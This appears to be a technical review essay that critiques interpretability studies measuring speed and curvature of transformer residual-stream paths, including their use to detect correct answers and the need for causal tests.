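| The layers together amplify a few directions far more than the rest | Replicated | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | The effective rank ranges from about 6 to 42, and the calculation leaves out other tokens |
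| Single coordinates trace loops | Seen once | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | A random walk produces about as many |

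## What the paths reveal about the computation

Inferring what a model is computing from regularities in how its states move requires further assumptions. The usual argument assumes that a layer can affect the prediction only through what it adds to the states, that a larger addition reflects more computation, and that a change in the direction of the additions reflects a change in the kind of computation. If all three assumptions hold, speed measures how much a model is computing, and curvature marks where the kind of computation changes.

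The architecture guarantees the first premise. The other two may hold roughly in trained models, but simple constructions show that neither holds in general.

### The same predictions from different paths

In GPT-2, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the state's coordinates before each sublayer and before the unembedding, so a layer can add the same number to all 1,024 coordinates without changing the output.

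Changing only the learned offsets of each layer's MLP can make every layer add an extra 1 to all 1,024 coordinates. If two successive steps originally have length 10, are at right angles to each other, and each have coordinates that average zero, this change lengthens both steps to √(100 + 1,024) ≈ 33.5 and reduces the turning angle between them from 90 to 24 degrees. If the layers instead alternate between adding 1 and subtracting 1, the angle rises to 156 degrees. All three versions of the model give the same probabilities for every text.

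The function a model computes therefore doesn't determine speed and curvature. The added amount can even depend on the text. If a neuron that responds to chemistry terms wrote only along this direction, we could identify chemistry texts perfectly from their speed, even though the model would not use that information.

Subtracting the mean from every state before measuring solves this particular problem. The example doesn't apply to Llama, whose RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. But in both models, multiplying the starting vectors and all sublayer outputs by 2 doubles every speed and leaves the predictions unchanged (apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the normalization), so raw speeds from two models are not comparable.

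### The same speeds and angles from different computations

Elhage and colleagues noted that rotating the whole space doesn't change what the model does, provided every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is rotated to match. Each state h becomes Qh, where Q is the rotation. (With LayerNorm, Q must leave the all-ones direction unchanged, and the reading matrices must first absorb the learned scale.) All speeds and angles stay the same, but the direction that used to make "dog" more likely may now make "cat" more likely or mean nothing in particular. We therefore can't work out what a layer has written from speeds and angles.

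The rotated model performs the same computation in different coordinates. Swapping the unembedding rows for "yes" and "no" in a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices does change the computation. Every state stays where it was, but the model now outputs "no" where it used to output "yes".

A path also doesn't show which mechanism produced a step. If a layer moves the state toward "Paris", an attention head may have copied the word from earlier in the text, or the MLP may have retrieved the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The step can be the same vector in both cases.

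Despite these examples, large steps may still usually matter in trained models, because weight decay somewhat discourages writing long vectors that no later component uses. This would have to be tested.

### Do reasoning prompts make paths turn more?

Pandey and colleagues claim that curvature tracks the complexity of a task. They calculated the mean turning angle for five families of 30 prompts each, and the order of the families was the same in all three models. The angles are in radians:

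| Family | Example | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical variations | "a small cat" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Members of a category | "cat" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous words | "I walked along the river bank" | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogies | "hot is to cold as fast is to" | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

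The paths for the reasoning prompts turn by 41 to 48 degrees per layer, and those for the lexical variations by 15 to 18. The abstract gives a range of 0.71 to 0.83 for reasoning and analogy together, but that range applies only to multi-step reasoning. The table comes from the appendix, which gives slightly higher values for analogies than the main text does.

The second row of the table is hard to reconcile with the complexity explanation. The category prompts are single words such as "cat" and "sedan", while the lexical variations are phrases such as "the cat" and "a large gray cat". Neither family requires reasoning, and "cat" appears among the examples of both. Yet the difference in angle between them is 43% to 50% as large as that between lexical variations and multi-step reasoning. Something other than complexity must have a large effect on the angle.

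Prompt length is an obvious candidate explanation. The reasoning prompts are several times as long as the lexical variations, and the researchers averaged the states over all tokens of a prompt. In a one-word prompt, the only token is the first, and first tokens can behave very differently from the rest. Reasoning prompts also contain periods and repeated words.

Pandey and colleagues ran the same prompts through models with random weights, where the differences between families fell below 0.05 radians. So averaging over different numbers of tokens can't produce the effect without training. But a trained model may have learned to treat first tokens, punctuation and repetition specially, and this control doesn't separate their effects from those of reasoning.

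A better control would remove the inference but keep the length and nearly all the wording. For example, one prompt ranks A above B and B above C, then asks the model to compare A with C. If the second premise ranked D above C instead, the premises would no longer determine the answer. The complexity explanation would be much more convincing if the original prompt still produced a more crooked path than the altered one, both at the last token and in the average.

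### When do the paths of ambiguous words separate?

The same researchers say that the two paths of an ambiguous word begin to separate at 20% to 25% of the network's depth in all three models. But in GPT-2, they see the distance between the paths begin to grow at layer 5, which is 42% of the way through the network. In TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, the distance has also grown about fivefold by the last layer.

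Some of the sentence pairs, such as "The bat flew at night" and "He swung the bat hard", can't isolate how the model distinguishes a word's meanings. In the first sentence, the model has processed only "The" before it reaches "bat", so that token's state can't reflect whether the bat is an animal. If the states are averages over the whole sentence, they include "flew" and "night", but the distance between the averages also reflects every other difference between the sentences.

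"River bank" and "savings bank" are a better pair, because the informative word comes first and "bank" keeps its position. A growing distance between the two states of "bank" still shows only that context has affected them. One could test whether the model uses the difference by swapping the two states at a given layer and checking whether the model continues the river sentence as if it were about money. The swap should have almost no effect at layers before the paths separate. If the separation encodes the meaning of "bank", the swap should begin to have an effect at the layer where the paths separate.

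### Curvature measured by its effect on word scores

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, tries to make curvature more meaningful by measuring it in terms of the output. If U is the unembedding matrix, a change v in the state counts as having the length

|v|_G = |Uv|

which is the length of the resulting change in all the word scores. Rotating the model leaves this length the same, and directions that the unembedding ignores don't count. The curvature at each layer is then

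κ = √( |a|² |v|² − (a·v)² ) / |v|³

where v is the average of the steps before and after the layer, a is the difference between them, and all lengths and products use the new measure.

The measure still counts some changes that have no effect. Raising every token's score by 1 leaves all probabilities the same, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it counts as a movement of 358. By comparison, raising one token's score by 5 counts as a movement of only 5, though it makes that token 148 times as likely relative to every other token. Subtracting the average score from every score would fix this. A harder problem is that the measure can miss changes that matter for the rest of the computation, because later layers may use directions that don't affect the unembedding's output.

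Manson used 20 sets of prompts, each with a neutral version and four versions that add what he calls concern. For example, "practice your delivery repeatedly" becomes "practice your delivery nervously" or "desperately". In Llama 3.2 3B, none of the four kinds of change raised mean curvature by more than 0.9%. The average absolute difference at individual tokens and layers was larger, at 8% to 11% of mean curvature, because increases and decreases partly cancel in the mean.

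Manson then tested whether strong wording changes curvature or speed more than moderate wording does. Two of eight comparisons were significant, both for positive wording in Llama, and none was significant in Gemma 3 1B. The plots show almost no difference between versions until the changed word, but the architecture guarantees this because a token's state can't depend on later tokens. Replacing any word would also change the states from that point on, and Manson acknowledges that he didn't test synonyms, scrambled prompts or random weights.

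κ also depends on scale. For a right-angle turn between two steps of length s, it equals 2.8/s, so doubling all steps halves κ without changing the shape of the path. Mean κ is about 2,000 times smaller in Gemma than in Llama, which Manson interprets as weaker bending. But the changes in speed are about 500 times larger in Gemma, so its steps are probably much longer, and this could explain most of the difference. The same dependence makes κ fall when speed rises, so the strong negative correlation between the two in Llama (−0.89) isn't good evidence of a trade-off between moving far and turning sharply. The turning angle would avoid this problem.

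### Predicting correct answers from steps

Path measurements might be useful even if nobody can interpret them. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these measurements can distinguish correct from incorrect answers. They gave a model a question followed by one of its possible answers and recorded every token's state after each layer.

The researchers first tested whether single numbers, such as speed, change in speed, curvature and total path length, could identify correct answers on four benchmarks. Speed worked best. In Llama 3.1 8B it sometimes did better than the model's own probabilities, but no measure did so consistently, and the results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent. These results are weak, given that the researchers knew the correct answers when they looked for useful rules. Using only the last token, only the answer's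 tokens or an average over tokens made the results worse.

They then trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one vector at a time, on the complete steps. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, it averaged 79.3% on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of a single state.

Much of this lead comes from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions. Without it, the lead over the probe shrinks from 8.8 to 4.2 points. The LSTM trained on science questions scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while an LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. Training on a different task rarely works that much better, so the result might come from a quirk of the benchmark or the scoring.

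Damirchi and colleagues argue that steps generalize better than states because subtracting successive states removes much of the information about particular words. Their controls support this only in part. The table gives average accuracy on benchmarks not used in training:

| Input to the detector | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of all tokens, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
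| States of all tokens, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Steps of the last token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | not reported |
| Steps of all tokens, without their order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

Detectors using states did better than those using steps after training on ARC-Challenge, about the same after ARC-Easy and worse after OpenBookQA. Adding the other tokens helped in one case and made almost no difference in the other. The order of the steps seems to matter more consistently, but the detector that ignored order was also a different kind of network. Giving the same LSTM the steps in shuffled order would be a cleaner test.

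### Why the starting point matters

The same step can have different effects depending on where it starts. If the state narrowly favors a wrong answer, a small step toward the right answer changes the prediction. The same step from a state that already favors the right answer only makes the model more confident.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests whether adding information about location improves the detector. The work comes from the same institute as Damirchi and colleagues' and keeps their LSTM to read motion. A second component receives the directions, but not the lengths, of the answer's states at six layers. A third assigns the answer's last state to one of 128 regions. A small network combines the three outputs into a score for each candidate answer, and the detector picks the answer with the highest score. The language model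 itself stays unchanged.

Averaged over three training sets and eight reasoning benchmarks, the percentages of correct choices were:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one state | 63.7 | 68.8 | 74.1 |
| Motion only | 66.4 | 68.6 | 71.6 |
| Motion and location | 74.7 | 82.3 | 82.2 |

In Llama, the full detector scored 7 to 12 points higher than motion alone on benchmarks it had not trained on. A motion reader with five times as many parameters as the full detector still scored about 10 points lower, so adding capacity didn't make up for the lack of location. The results also depended on the depth at which the detector read location. It chose correctly in 63.7% of cases with states from the first third of the network, 75.6% with the middle third and 69.5% with the last third.

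Motion contributes, but on science questions most of the useful signal is in where the states are. In a variant that scores each reader separately, direction alone reached 73.2% on ARC-Challenge, motion alone 59.4% and all three together 75.1%. On VitaminC, which tests whether evidence supports a claim, motion did better than direction, at 60.3% against 53.1%.

The paper concludes that motion under-determines the computation. A single step certainly does. But a complete sequence of steps contains nearly all the information about location, because

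h(l) = h(0) + d(0) + d(1) + ... + d(l−1)

The steps omit just the starting vector, which in Llama depends only on the token. A network could add up the steps to recover how far each state has moved from its start. The experiment therefore shows that the motion reader didn't learn to do this well from the available training data, and that supplying the location directly helps.

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that, in written reasoning, the signal for a correct outcome is mixed up with the type of reasoning step, such as making a plan or recalling a fact. A detector that ignores the type of step will therefore probably miss part of the signal.

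### Answer length, wording and a failed replication

A detector could succeed because correct answers tend to be shorter or use particular words. The reasoning-error study excludes two benchmarks because always choosing the shortest answer gets 88.8% and 95.9% of their questions right. This rule scores below chance on all the others, which the paper treats as free of the problem.

A score well below chance can also be informative. On ARC-Challenge, the shortest answer is correct only 9.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Unless ties explain this, a detector could improve its score by avoiding the shortest answer. Reporting the accuracy of always picking the longest answer would show how much length helps to identify the correct answer.

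To check whether the readers were picking up on wording, the researchers tried to predict a numerical summary of each answer's text from each reader's output. The output explained less than 1% of the variation, compared with 9% for the last token's state at layer 14 and 19% for the average state over the answer. The readers clearly don't pass on most of the wording, but they could still depend on a small part of it. A detector that responded only to the word "not" would also pass this test, because a single yes/no feature explains very little of how answers differ. Paraphrasing the answers without changing their correctness would be a more informative test.

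The motion reader also did much worse in the new study than in the original one. When trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 62.2%, while the linear probe's fell only from 75.3% to 69.0%. The new study lets the probe use its best layer and counts a question as correct only if the right answer outscores every alternative, so the two sets of numbers may not be fully comparable. Still, the motion reader no longer beats the probe after training on ARC-Challenge, though it does beat the probe after training on each of the other five benchmarks. The evidence that steps transfer better than states is therefore weaker than the original results suggest.

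### Does the model use what a detector can read?

A detector that identified correct answers perfectly from the steps would prove that the steps contain information about correctness. The model might still never use that information, as with the neuron that responds to chemistry terms.

The detector is more accurate than the model's own scoring of answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the answer with the highest probability per token is right in 55% of cases on the eight reasoning benchmarks, while the full detector averages 73% over six training sets. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal the detector uses. The model assigns each token a probability before reading it, whereas the detector uses the states after the model has read the whole answer. The model might still use the signal in what it writes next.

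A layer receives a token's current state, with no separate record of the previous state or the last step. If two paths reach the same state at the same layer, and the earlier tokens' states also match from that layer on, both paths continue identically, even if one was straight and the other turned sharply. A token's turning angle can therefore affect its own prediction only through the state it leads to. Later tokens have slightly more access to the path, because their attention uses the earlier token's state at each successive layer, but they would still have to reconstruct the path from those separate states.

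Several interventions could test whether the model uses the information in the steps. One is to remove the part of a step that a detector relies on and check whether this changes the model's own judgment of the answer more than removing a random part of the same length does. Another is to transplant a step between two prompts that differ in only one fact. If the answer changes to match the prompt the step came from, that step carried the relevant information. Repeating the transplant from different starting states would show how much its effect depends on where the step begins.

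Testing curvature itself is harder because any change to the angle also changes the state. The test would need pairs of equal-sized changes at the same layer, one that alters the angle and one that doesn't. King and colleagues' experiment on sequence paths is a reason for caution, because their random shifts changed the angle without reliably affecting the model's uncertainty.

None of these path studies intervenes on depth paths in this way. Pandey et al. and Manson list causal tests as future work, and Damirchi et al. suggest using their detector to decide where to intervene.

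### What circuit analysis adds

Circuit analysis tries to identify which attention heads and MLPs produce a behavior and what each of them reads and writes. A well-known example is how models continue repeated text. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Zorbel" and later contains "Marie" again. An attention head in an early layer adds to the representation of "Zorbel" the information that "Marie" came before it. At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "Zorbel" and copies it into the prediction.

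On the depth path of the second "Marie", all of this appears as a step toward "Zorbel". The path doesn't show where the name came from. It also doesn't show that the early head had to mark the name first, because that happened at another token. The circuit explanation can also be tested. If it is right, disabling the early head should stop the later one from finding the name, and the mechanism should work for invented names, which an MLP couldn't have memorized.

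Path measurements cover the whole model without requiring a guess about which components matter, so they are most useful for choosing which tokens and layers to examine. If the paths for two closely matched prompts first separate at a particular token and layer, researchers can start by swapping the outputs of the components there between the two prompts.

The two approaches also fit together mathematically, because each step is the sum of what the attention heads and the MLP add, plus any learned offset. For a fixed direction r, such as the difference between the unembedding vectors for two possible answers,

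r·d(l) = r·(output of head 1) + r·(output of head 2) + ... + r·(output of the MLP)

This gives each component's exact contribution to the movement along r, but not its full effect on the answer, since later layers may amplify, reverse or leave unused its output. Finding the full effect requires changing the component's output and running the rest of the model.
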